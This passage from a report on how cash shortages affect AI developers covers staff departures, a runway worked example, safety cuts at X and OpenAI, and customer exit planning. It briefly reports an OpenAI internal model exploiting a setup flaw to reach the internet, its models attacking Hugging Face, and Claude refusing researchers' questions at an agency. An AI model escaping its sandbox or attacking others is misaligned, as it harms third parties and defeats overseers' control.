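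Two findings by Baghai and colleagues suggest that most of these people left by choice, rather than being dismissed because they were expensive. Swedish firms with more than ten employees have to lay off their newest staff first, but the most skilled workers tended to leave before their turn. They were also no more likely than other workers to claim unemployment benefits as a result of the firm's distress.

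Another possibility is that the firms failed because their best people had left. To test this, the researchers looked at exporters whose foreign sales suddenly lost value when exchange rates moved. The shock made bankruptcy more likely only at exporters that already had a lot of debt. After this financial trouble began, their top talent became more likely to leave than top talent at exporters with little debt.

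The failing firms kept recruiting skilled people at about the same rate as before while more were leaving, so hiring did not make up for the losses. In 2016, Brown and Matsa studied recruitment directly, using data from an online job-search site. They found that companies in financial distress kept advertising jobs but received fewer applications, and that the average quality of applicants fell. The finding about quality is less certain, because they often had to infer quality from the area where an applicant lived.

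The typical firm in the Swedish study had 18 employees five years before it failed, and the main results cover only men. A large AI developer could afford retention bonuses that such a firm could not, but it may depend on a few researchers whom every competitor would like to hire. A larger company can hire several of them at once, as Google did in 2024 with Character.AI's founders and some of its researchers. Because developers pay staff partly in shares, a lower valuation effectively cuts their pay, and the best employees will probably have other offers.

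Departures and cuts then affect the product. Arping and Lóránth cite research showing that companies bought largely with borrowed money cut their capital spending by 33% relative to others in their industry in the two years after the purchase. Another study found that manufacturers reduced research and development soon after taking on more debt. Many of these companies were not failing, and some may have cut wasteful projects, but a developer short of cash would face similar pressure to cut spending.

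An AI developer would feel the consequences sooner than most manufacturers. If a developer relied on new models as heavily as Anthropic does, a six-month delay to its next one would leave most of its income dependent on a product that customers were used to replacing.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has revenue of $100 million a month. Its variable costs, which rise and fall with use, are 30% of revenue, and its fixed costs are $90 million a month. It keeps $70 million after variable costs, so it loses $20 million a month. With $400 million in cash, it has a runway of 20 months.

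The developer then loses a fifth of its revenue. It keeps $56 million of the remaining $80 million, its monthly loss rises to $34 million and its runway falls to 11.8 months. From here on, customers react to the runway. Revenue holds steady when the runway is 12 months or more, shrinks by 4% a month when it is between 6 and 12 months, and shrinks by 13% a month when it is below 6. The runway at the start of each month determines any fall in the following month's revenue.

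The table compares three cases. In one, the developer does nothing. In the other two, it cuts fixed costs by $20 million a month. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Month | Revenue, no cut | Runway at start of month, no cut | Cash at end of month, no cut | Cash at end, cut from month five | Cash at end, cut from month one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 11.8 months | 366 | 366 | 386 |
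| 2 | 77 | 10.1 months | 330 | 330 | 372 |
| 3 | 74 | 8.6 months | 291 | 291 | 358 |
| 4 | 71 | 7.2 months | 251 | 251 | 344 |
| 5 | 68 | 5.9 months | 208 | 228 | 330 |
| 6 | 59 | 4.3 months | 160 | 204 | 316 |
| 7 | 51 | 3.0 months | 106 | 178 | 302 |
| 8 | 45 | 1.8 months | 47 | 150 | 288 |
| 9 | 39 | 0.8 months | runs out | 120 | 274 |
| 10 | | | | 86 | 260 |
| 11 | | | | 46 | 246 |
| 12 | | | | 3 | 232 |
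| 13 | | | | runs out | 218 |

Without a cut, the cash runs out in month nine. It would have lasted until month twelve if customers had not reacted to the runway.

Cutting fixed costs immediately reduces the monthly loss to $14 million and extends the runway to more than 28 months, so revenue stops falling. But the developer is still losing money. If nothing else improved, its runway would drop below 12 months in month 18, customers would start leaving again and the cash would run out in month 24. The early cut gives the developer 17 months of steady revenue in which to find investors, a buyer or new customers.

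Making the same cut at the start of month five only delays running out of cash until month 13. In month five the developer has $251 million in cash and revenue of $68 million, so even after the cut its runway is only 11.2 months, and customers continue to leave. It would have to cut about $34 million a month to get the runway that the $20 million cut would have given it in month one. If customers didn't react to the runway, the late $20 million cut would keep the developer going until month 23.

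These results depend on the assumptions, some much more than others:

- Fixed costs matter a great deal. Suppose variable costs were 60% of revenue and fixed costs $60 million, which gives the same $20 million loss at the start. With the same customer behavior and no cut, the cash would last until month thirteen.
- The rates at which customers leave are invented, but the end date is not very sensitive to them. Halving both rates moves it from month nine to month ten.
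- The cut does no harm in the example. In reality it might delay a model or drive away staff. If the immediate cut cost the developer another tenth of its revenue, its runway would still be about 20 months, so it could afford some damage.
- Nobody invests or lends during the whole period. A large enough investment in month two would stop the decline as effectively as the early cut.
- Suppliers don't change their terms. If the developer paid $50 million a month for computing and had to bring its payments forward by two months, it would need an extra $100 million at once. Right after the initial loss of revenue, this would shorten its runway from 11.8 months to 8.8.

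The example also assumes that customers know the developer's runway. Customers of a private developer would have to guess it from news reports, so they might react too late or respond to a false alarm. Arping and Lóránth argue that companies therefore have a reason to publish their finances after a shock. During the Asian financial crisis of 1998, public announcements by companies on the South Korean stock exchange rose by 80%. A developer can calm its customers by publishing a sound balance sheet, but publishing a weak one would probably frighten them.

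### Anthropic's loss of Pentagon work

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tests the idea that a visible loss of customers starts a decline. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk, the department made a formal determination on March 3, 2026 that barred Anthropic's products from department contracts. The department relied on two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

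Besides threatening the Pentagon's own purchases, the label allowed the government to stop contractors and subcontractors from using Anthropic's products, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. A company that used Claude in its work for the Pentagon might therefore have to remove it or give up the work. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products and set itself a deadline of September 30 to end all activities involving the company.

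In August a California judge struck down the designation under one of the laws and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The law in the Washington case defines supply chain risk more broadly and, in the majority's view, doesn't require hostile intent. Anthropic was still contesting that ruling in mid-November. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq.

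The dispute could have made other customers doubt the product. The appeals court accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Yet Anthropic took in more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year. In November, less than two months after the court's decision, the company completed its record stock market listing.

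The loss was small compared with Anthropic's growth. Its revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year, or roughly 25% a month. At that rate, a company can replace government contracts worth less than 2% of its revenue in about three days. The loss also gave a bank or software company no reason to think Anthropic was running out of money, because the Pentagon's objection was to limits that Anthropic placed on military use.

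The case shows that a developer can lose a famous customer, and have a government warn others against its products, without declining. It is weak evidence of how a developer with slow growth and little cash would fare, because Anthropic had neither problem. No one knows how much faster Anthropic would have grown without the dispute.

### What breaks the loops

Switching costs, the expense and trouble of moving to another supplier, discourage existing customers from leaving, which gives a struggling developer more time to recover. But customers may realise before they sign that their supplier could fail and leave them with those costs, as buyers do in the model in *Product Market Performance, Switching Costs, and Liquidation Values*. A developer that makes its model hard to replace may therefore keep more of its existing customers in a crisis but find it harder to attract new ones.

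The developer could instead make its service more like its competitors', for example by accepting requests in the same format. In Arping and Lóránth's model, companies with a lot of debt do something similar, because customers have less to fear if they can easily get a substitute. But price competition would be tougher, and current customers could leave more easily, so this approach probably works better before a crisis than during one.

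When demand is growing, new customers can replace departing ones before investors notice the loss. This helps most when the new customers pay more than they cost to serve. But growth can also hide a loss of customers until the market slows, and by then the developer may have signed compute commitments based on the earlier growth.

Long contracts stop customers from leaving on a rumor. Diamond and Dybvig describe a similar remedy for banks, which can suspend withdrawals once a certain share of depositors have taken their money out. Depositors who know the bank will do this have no reason to rush, because enough money will remain for those who wait. Knowing that others have committed for two years can similarly reassure a customer. The protection weakens as renewal dates approach, especially if many contracts end at the same time.

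A fixed contract can prevent a cloud company from suddenly demanding payment in advance, but it also commits the developer to costs it can't reduce when revenue falls. In the worked example, high fixed costs do more damage than the exact speed at which customers leave.

A rich backer can stop a run by promising to cover a shortfall. Deposit insurance does this for banks. Depositors who believe they will get their money back whatever happens don't rush to withdraw it, and in Diamond and Dybvig's model the insurer may never have to pay. The promise has to be credible, which is why Diamond and Dybvig consider a government, with its power to tax, a natural provider.

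Blakeley cites a Financial Times estimate that Nvidia has provided its customers with around $100 billion in equity investments and more than $530 billion in guarantees and lease backing, with OpenAI among the main beneficiaries. Such support could carry one developer through a bad year, but it would be less reliable in an industry-wide slump, because many of Nvidia's customers might need help just as its own sales were falling. Blakeley warns that trouble at OpenAI could then spread quickly to the companies connected with it.

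## Which safety work suffers when money is short, and how to tell

The worked example above assumed that cutting fixed costs early did no harm, but a real developer has to decide what to cut. Safety maintenance is easy to cut because skipping it saves money at once and customers are slow to notice. Studies of airlines, factories and consumer products mostly find that safety gets somewhat worse when money is short. There is much less evidence on AI developers. The best-documented one, OpenAI, has broken up safety teams but has also, for safety reasons, stopped training its strongest models.

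### Why safety work is easy to cut

Factory managers face a similar choice over repairs, training and safer equipment. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, drew on conversations with industrial safety specialists to explain why this spending is vulnerable. It pays off slowly, through fewer stoppages and lawsuits, so a company short of cash may skip it even when it would more than pay for itself. Serious accidents are also rare, so it is hard to convince investors that the spending works. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

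These cuts may not show up in a company's accounts. Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, and much of the cost is staff time. An AI developer could move researchers to a product team for a few weeks, or give its testers less computing time, without changing its published figures.

Part of the benefit of safety work goes to people other than the developer. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. The developer bears only the damage to its reputation and whatever a court or regulator makes it pay.

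Debt can give a developer's owners a reason to gamble. Suppose a developer owes its lenders $100 million, due in three months, and has a new model almost ready. If it spends the three months testing the model, the company will be worth $90 million. If it releases the model now, there is an even chance that the company will be worth $150 million or that an accident will leave it worth $10 million and do $60 million of harm to other people.

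| Who gains or loses | Test for three months | Release now (average of the two outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | $0 | $25 million |
| Lenders | $90 million | $55 million |
| Other people | $0 | −$30 million |
| Total | $90 million | $50 million |

The owners get only what remains after the lenders are paid their $100 million. Testing leaves the owners with nothing, while an immediate release gives them a 50% chance of $50 million. They therefore prefer to release immediately, even though this leaves everyone together $40 million worse off.

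If the same developer had another $200 million in cash and had to pay for any harm it caused, testing would leave the owners with $190 million and an immediate release would leave them with $150 million on average, so they would test. Liability deters this company because it has money to lose, but a nearly insolvent company can't pay much compensation whatever a court decides.

A developer financed mainly by shareholders has less reason to gamble this way. But compute commitments are rather like debt, because the developer owes the money whether or not its next model succeeds.

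All this suggests that a struggling developer will first cut the work that nobody would miss for a while. Alignment research is probably the most likely to be cut, along with slower kinds of testing and the engineering that keeps filters up to date. The staff who answer urgent complaints are more likely to be kept, because complainants who get no reply may go to a journalist. Security for the model weights might or might not be cut, because a theft would be a disaster, but a company that relaxes its controls may go years without one.

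### What pulls the other way

Accidents cost companies money too. Cohn and Wardlaw found that firms were worth 6.1% less for each standard deviation (a measure of how much figures vary) their injury rate was higher. They could not rule out other explanations, but a dangerous employer may well have to pay higher wages, and it loses working time whenever someone is hurt.

Lawsuits and public pressure can also make a developer give up business for safety, as when Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in 2025. Regulators can act before anyone is hurt, though only on what they inspect. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, found that firms with more debt had fewer violations of US workplace safety rules. This surprising result may reflect the study's small size, but Cohn and Wardlaw also suggest that firms may save money in ways that make injuries more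 likely without breaking a rule.

Customers who can easily leave are another restraint, and supermarkets provide good evidence of how strong that restraint is. US government staff visit shops every month to record prices and note missing items. Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty*, used these records to show that supermarket companies with a lot of debt ran out of goods more often, by 8 to 9% according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5* (2011). After Safeway borrowed heavily in 1986, it cut its inventory by $75 million, which saved $19 million a year. Matsa estimated that the cut reduced Safeway's long-run profits by about $68 million, because shoppers who keep finding gaps on the shelves eventually go elsewhere.

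By contrast, Matsa found in *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (2011) that shortages fell by about a third at stores facing competition from Walmart.

A bank that uses an AI model will notice slow or wrong answers, but it can't see whether anyone is guarding the model's weights or studying how the next model might misbehave. The bank's business therefore gives the developer a strong reason to keep the service reliable and a weaker one to maintain safeguards that protect other people.

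### How much safety suffers in other industries

Airlines keep the best records. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Because an accident itself reduces profits, Rose compared each year's accidents with the airline's operating margin the year before, meaning its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. In simplified form, the model is:

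expected accidents = D × exp(b × m + other factors)

D is the number of flights in thousands, m is the previous year's margin and exp is the exponential function. The other factors include the length of flights, the airline's experience, the year, and whether it flew abroad or in Alaska. Rose estimated b at −0.97. If an airline's margin rose by 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation), it would have about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average rate for the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

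The estimate is only borderline statistically significant, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years. This makes it less likely that the effect is simply due to some airlines having bad managers who neglected both profits and safety.

Small airlines accounted for most of the effect. Rose's estimates imply 14 to 19% fewer accidents at small airlines for the same rise in margin, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are so rare that this could be due to chance, but the difference was much clearer in airlines' reports of near misses and other hazards. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may inspect them more closely. US AI developers have no equivalent of the FAA, so being large might protect them less than it protects airlines.

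A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a different pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether it met that goal. A listed AI developer trying to meet a quarterly forecast could be in the same position even with billions in the bank.

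In a 2013 study, Phillips and Sertsios found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals, but that service improved among airlines that had entered bankruptcy, as Cohn and Wardlaw recount. One likely reason is that bankruptcy lets an airline pause payments on its old debts, which frees cash for running flights. These findings are about service rather than safety, and passengers notice poor service at once. But if AI developers follow the same pattern, the greatest danger comes in the months before a bankruptcy filing, when no court is supervising the company.

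The best evidence that lack of money causes workplace injuries comes from Cohn and Wardlaw's data. They matched injury records from US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the listed companies that owned the workplaces. When a company's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average. That is larger than earlier estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a fine reduces injuries.

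Badly run companies might both borrow more and injure more people, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. These were a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the oil price. The results implied that increasing a firm's cash flow by one standard deviation would reduce its injury rate by 8 to 12%. Some hidden difference between the companies could still explain one of these results, but it is unlikely to explain all three, because different companies gained or lost each time.

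Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety deteriorated after companies broke the terms of a loan, which gives lenders more say in how a company is run. Earlier research had mostly stressed the benefits of lenders' oversight of managers. When an AI developer renegotiates a loan, it is therefore a good time to ask about its safety staff.

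Customers also face greater risks. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall products and had more frequent and more serious recalls. Their evidence included two sudden losses of cash flow that hit whole industries. Firms with more debt falling due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls. A recall happens only after someone has found a fault, so these figures may miss some of the harm at companies that also cut their testing.

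In the studies that measure accidents or injuries, the effect of fairly ordinary differences in finances is mostly between 5 and 20%. The effect could be much larger at a company a few months from collapse. The figures are also hard to apply to AI because there is no standard count of AI accidents to compare with a developer's profits.

### X's cuts to its safety staff

Elon Musk bought the social network X, then called Twitter, in October 2022 in a deal that left it with about $13 billion of new debt, and he soon dismissed much of the workforce. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later used a legal notice to obtain unusually detailed figures on the company's safety staff. The table comes from eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024). Staff numbers are for the day before the purchase and for May 31, 2023, and response times are medians for the nine months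 before the purchase and the seven months after it.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Content moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
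| Response to reports of hateful tweets | 10 hours | 12 hours | +20% |
| Response to reports of hateful direct messages | 16 hours | 28 hours | +75% |

X cut engineers far more deeply than moderators, whose number fell by 13%. This fits the idea that a company keeps the staff who handle current complaints and cuts those who would improve the system later. Responses slowed most for direct messages, where X had no automatic tools to detect hate and relied entirely on user reports. X also disbanded its council of outside safety advisers in December 2022 and did not replace it.

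*Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, from the regulator eSafety, states only that the staff cuts and the delays coincided, and there are other possible causes. X reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, apparently all in Australia, without monitoring them more closely than other accounts. Reports of hateful conduct also rose from about 3,100 a day to about 3,800, so the remaining staff had more to do. They became at most slightly more lenient, since X upheld 0.86% of reports before the purchase and 0.75% afterwards.

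Money wasn't the only motive for the cuts. Musk had criticized Twitter's moderation before he bought the company, and he might have cut these teams even if it had been highly profitable.

X disclosed even this much only because eSafety legally required it to. eSafety extended the deadline twice, and several of X's answers were still wrong, irrelevant or badly incomplete. The regulator had already fined X A$610,500 for failing to comply with an earlier notice about child abuse material, and X did not pay the fine and challenged it in court. Someone who wants similar figures from an AI developer usually has to rely on what the developer chooses to publish.

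### OpenAI's safety teams and training pauses

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. In October 2024 the company closed a second team, which advised on readiness for human-level AI, and in February 2026 it closed a third, which worked on the company's mission.

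That summer, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and the company was merging safety with research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) linked the move to a wider restructuring.

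OpenAI denied disbanding its AI risk team. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the newspaper's account that senior members had moved to other teams to work on the same dangers. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) also treats the closure as disputed. Both sides could be describing the same reorganization. An outsider would need to know how many people did this work before and after the change, and how much computing power they had, to tell whether safety suffered.

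OpenAI stopped training models twice in one summer and autumn because of safety problems. The first pause followed the disclosure that its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates that pause to July, but Axios reported that OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its training on August 18.

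OpenAI announced the second pause in late September and resumed training on October 1. The pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. An internal research model had exploited a mistake in the system's setup to get limited access to the internet, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. Before restarting, OpenAI added safeguards. It also had testers attack its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws. Its most advanced models now train without access to the live internet.

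OpenAI was also trying to raise money that September. A pause delays the next model while the developer keeps paying most of its computing bill, and OpenAI was losing about $120 million in cash a day, based on its average for 2026. So a developer that needs money can still choose to hold back its models.

The closures and pauses don't show how much OpenAI's finances affected its decisions. It closed two of the teams in 2024, when investors were eager to fund it. That October it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. By August 2026 its annualized revenue had risen to about $40 billion, from $24 billion at the end of 2025, and it had recently completed a share buyback of nearly $7 billion. Anthropic was growing even faster, so OpenAI had a reason to put more people on products whether or not it was short of cash.

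The pauses also had several possible motives. Condon reports that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for the same. The incidents were also becoming public, and an investor considering shares before a stock market listing might worry more about another cyberattack than about a two-week delay to a model.

A pause after an alarming incident also differs from the preventive work that suffers in Cohn and Wardlaw's account. A company could respond well to emergencies and still neglect the research and testing that would make them rarer. To isolate the effect of money, researchers would need comparable records of safety work from several developers whose cash changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to safety, but developers don't publish such records.

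### A checklist for outsiders

Customers, journalists and regulators can look for signs that a developer is cutting safety maintenance. Comparing a developer with its own record over several quarters works better than comparing it with its rivals, because companies define safety jobs and incidents differently.

| Sign | What to compare | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers | People working on each safety task, including contractors, on the same date each quarter | A steady total can conceal the loss of engineers or senior researchers. A closed team may have moved its work elsewhere |
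| Testing time before release | Days between testers receiving the final version of a model and the public receiving it | Automatic tests can make a short period adequate. In a long one, testers may have had an old version or too little computing |
| Response times | Median time to act on reports of abuse or security flaws, and the time for the slowest tenth | An automatic reply can stop the clock before anyone has read the report. Delays may come from a surge in reports |
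| Missing reports | Whether test results appear when a model is released, and whether incident reports continue | A late report may only mean poor organization. Fewer incidents may mean that fewer people are looking |
| Lapsed commitments | Dated promises about staff, computing or testing, checked against what happened | A developer may rewrite a promise before breaking it, or keep it in name with fewer people |

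Staff numbers need the most careful reading. At X, the overall figure fell by 30%, but the company lost four-fifths of its safety engineers. At OpenAI, reports that a team has closed may exaggerate the change if its members carry on with the same work. It is more useful to ask a developer how many people spend most of their time on a particular task, such as testing for dangerous biological knowledge, and how many did so a year ago.

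Testing time is easier to interpret if you know what the tests are. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, when they had previously had months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This is plausible for tests that a computer can score, but less convincing for tests in which an expert needs weeks to find out what a patient attacker could do with a model.

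A missing safety report is weak evidence of financial trouble. Google, one of the richest companies in the world, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety report until weeks later. Incident counts can be even more misleading. Rose warned that careful airlines may report a larger share of their near misses than careless ones, and among the largest airlines, reported incidents rose with profits. Customers should worry if an AI developer reports fewer incidents just after cutting its monitoring staff.

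It helps to save a copy of each commitment on the day the developer makes it. OpenAI's promise to the superalignment team was unusually easy to check because it specified an amount of computing power. An outsider couldn't show that a developer had broken a promise to "invest in safety".

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. They are stronger evidence when two or three appear together soon after a financial shock, such as a failed funding round or a broken loan agreement, and when the developer stops publishing figures it used to release. A customer who sees this should ask who now does the safety work and request recent test results. If the developer can't answer, the customer has good reason to prepare to leave while the service is still running normally.

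## What customers can arrange before a supplier fails

A customer that wants to be able to leave a supplier needs a tested exit plan for moving to another supplier or working without the service. The cheapest part of the plan is keeping copies of the customer's own files. The most expensive part is a right to take over the supplier's model and run it, which is also the part least likely to work if the model is large.

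A service can stop with almost no warning even when the supplier has plenty of money. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. It had been public for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few businesses can have depended on it, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. If Anthropic had run out of money instead, all its models could have stopped together.

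### How much preparation a service needs

A full exit plan for every use of AI would cost more than it saves. Shelby suggests sorting uses by how much they matter to the firm and what the firm could do if it lost them. A use is substitutable if another model could take over with acceptable effort, degradable if the firm could manage for a while with a simpler method, and irreducible if there is no workable alternative. Uses that are both important and irreducible need the most attention, and the firm should try to move them out of that group.

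In one of Shelby's examples, a bank's chatbot answers customers' first questions. The chatbot is important but degradable, because the bank's contact center still has enough staff to take the calls. If the bank later shrinks the contact center because the chatbot works so well, it loses its fallback without anyone deciding to give it up. In another example, a firm replaces the fixed rules that flag suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules. It could have kept a usable fallback by maintaining them.

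Shelby argues that a written fallback plan doesn't protect customers if their staff can't carry it out. Staff who are supposed to take over from a model need time to do the work and must practice it often enough to remember how.

A firm should also list everything it buys from one developer. A chatbot, a document checker and a few office tools may each be easy to do without for a week, but losing them all at once would be harder to manage.

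### Copies, saved tests and a second supplier

A customer can export its data without special help while the supplier is operating normally. It should save the results it may need later, the documents it uploaded and its prompts (the standing instructions it gives the model). It should also keep a list of the accounts its AI agents can access, so that it can cancel that access. If it waits until the supplier announces its closure, the export tool may be overloaded, or the exported files may be readable only with the supplier's software.

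Some of the material a customer creates with one supplier's model won't work with another. Many companies search their documents using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Each supplier's model produces different numbers, so the customer has to keep the original documents and convert them again after switching. A company may also have paid for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a model to its work. The supplier usually keeps the resulting weights, so the customer should save the training examples and be ready to fine-tune another model with them.

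The customer should also save a few hundred real tasks with answers that its own staff have approved. Without them, it can't tell how much worse a replacement is.

Keeping a second supplier ready costs more, because the customer must sign a contract, finish its security checks and connect its software in advance. The customer can then switch within hours, either manually or automatically when the main service returns too many errors. Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between the customer's products and the model, so that engineers can change the supplier in one place. This works best if the customer avoids features that only one supplier offers, which may include some of the best.

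A second supplier can fail at the same time as the first, for example because both rent computers from the same cloud company. If a large developer closes, thousands of its customers may turn to its rivals in the same week, and a rival that is short of chips will probably serve its existing customers first. Government action can also affect several developers at once. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed a release at the government's request in the same month that Anthropic withdrew its two models.

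Buying Claude through both Amazon and Google would protect a customer from a failure at one of the cloud companies, but not necessarily from a failure at Anthropic. A model with published weights is safer in this respect because the customer can download it in advance and run it on computers rented from any company that has them, and nobody can take the copy back. However, the model may do the work less well, and the customer has to run its own safeguards.

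### Contract terms

Large customers can often negotiate their contracts, while consumers and small firms usually have to accept the standard terms. These are the terms most relevant to a failing supplier:

| Term | What triggers it | What the customer receives | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The supplier decides to close a service or retire a model | An agreed time to move, such as 180 days | The money runs out before the notice period ends |
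| Help with moving | Either side ends the contract | Usable exports and some of the supplier's engineering time at a fixed price | The engineers who know the system have left |
| Fixed model version | The supplier releases a new version | The old version for an agreed time, so that tested products keep working | The supplier can't afford to run old versions, or has to change one for safety reasons |
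| Refund | The service ends before a prepaid period does | The price of the unused months | The customer has to wait in line with other creditors |
| Early warning | The supplier's runway falls below an agreed length, or it breaks the terms of a loan | Time to move before the trouble becomes public | The supplier reports late, or the warning starts a run |

Most of these promises lose much of their value when the supplier is insolvent. Suppose a customer pays $1.2 million for a year of service and the supplier closes after four months. The customer is owed $800,000, but if creditors like it recover 10% of what they are owed, it gets $80,000. Paying $100,000 a month would have limited the loss to one month's fee. A US bankruptcy court can also let the supplier drop the contract, so the customer should, where possible, choose arrangements that don't need the supplier's cooperation.

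An early warning is most likely to start a run if every large customer receives it on the same day. A supplier may be more willing to warn a few customers in confidence, but smaller customers would then find out last.

A fixed model version protects a customer from changes that make its product less accurate, but it should not stop the developer from dealing with a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree with customers in advance that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model after an incident, and that developers define fallback options for those who depend on it. A good contract would therefore let the developer act at once in an emergency but require it to tell the customer what has changed and what to use in the meantime.

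### Escrow and the right to step in

In software escrow, the supplier deposits its source code with a third party, the escrow agent. The contract lists the events that release the deposit, such as insolvency or a failure to maintain the product. When one occurs, the customer receives the code and a license to use it. US bankruptcy law restricts clauses that take effect solely because a company has filed for bankruptcy, so ten days without service may be a safer trigger than the filing. If the product is an ordinary accounting program, a competent programmer can often get the code running on a normal server. The arrangement fails if the deposit is old or incomplete, so a careful customer pays the agent to build a working copy from it while the supplier is still in business.

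A deposit of model weights is much harder to use. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the customer would need at least 13 chips to hold the model. It would probably rent 16, because these chips usually come in servers of eight. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, one copy of the model would cost about $35,000 a month, with no spare if a server breaks. A customer that had been paying the developer $5,000 a month for a share of its machines would pay seven times as much, before hiring anyone to run the servers.

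It would also need the serving system, the software that divides the model among the chips and handles many requests at once. Developers often adapt this software to particular hardware. If the deposited system runs on Google's chips, a customer that has rented Nvidia's would need to do a lot of engineering to adapt it, and the people who could do that fastest will have just lost their jobs at the developer or already joined a competitor. The deposit should also include the filters and monitoring tools, which somebody would have to keep up to date.

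Escrow can also undermine safety. If 200 customers have a right to the same weights, one closure produces 200 copies. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of losing its copy to a thief within a year, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A thief or any of the customers could then run the model without safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take care even when only partners can access the weights, and releasing the weights to hundreds of companies is hard to reconcile with that advice.

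A step-in right lets a customer, or an operator the customer chooses, temporarily take over the service where it already runs, without making copies of it. The right might take effect after a long outage or a notice that the supplier is about to close. The customer gets access to the supplier's cloud accounts and permission to use the model, and may offer the supplier's engineers short contracts to stay.

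A customer can arrange to take control of the supplier's system if the supplier fails. This is practical when the supplier runs a separate system for that customer. On a shared system, the customer would also gain control over everyone else's service and perhaps their data. The cloud company hosting the system may refuse to continue until someone pays the old bills, and after a bankruptcy filing customers may need the court's permission to take control.

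Large customers could instead agree in advance to pay for one operator to serve all of them while they move. If a service costs $4 million a month to run and 40 customers split the cost of three months equally, each pays $300,000, which may be cheap for a company facing a year of rebuilding. But each customer would prefer the others to pay, so they would need to commit the money before the supplier is in trouble.

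Escrow makes the most sense for small, specialized models. A model with eight billion weights fits on a single chip, and a model that reads dental X-rays is of little use to a criminal. If the customer already has staff who can run the model, putting a copy in escrow is a reasonable precaution.

### The substitution drill

A drill shows whether a fallback works and how long the switch takes. It has five steps:

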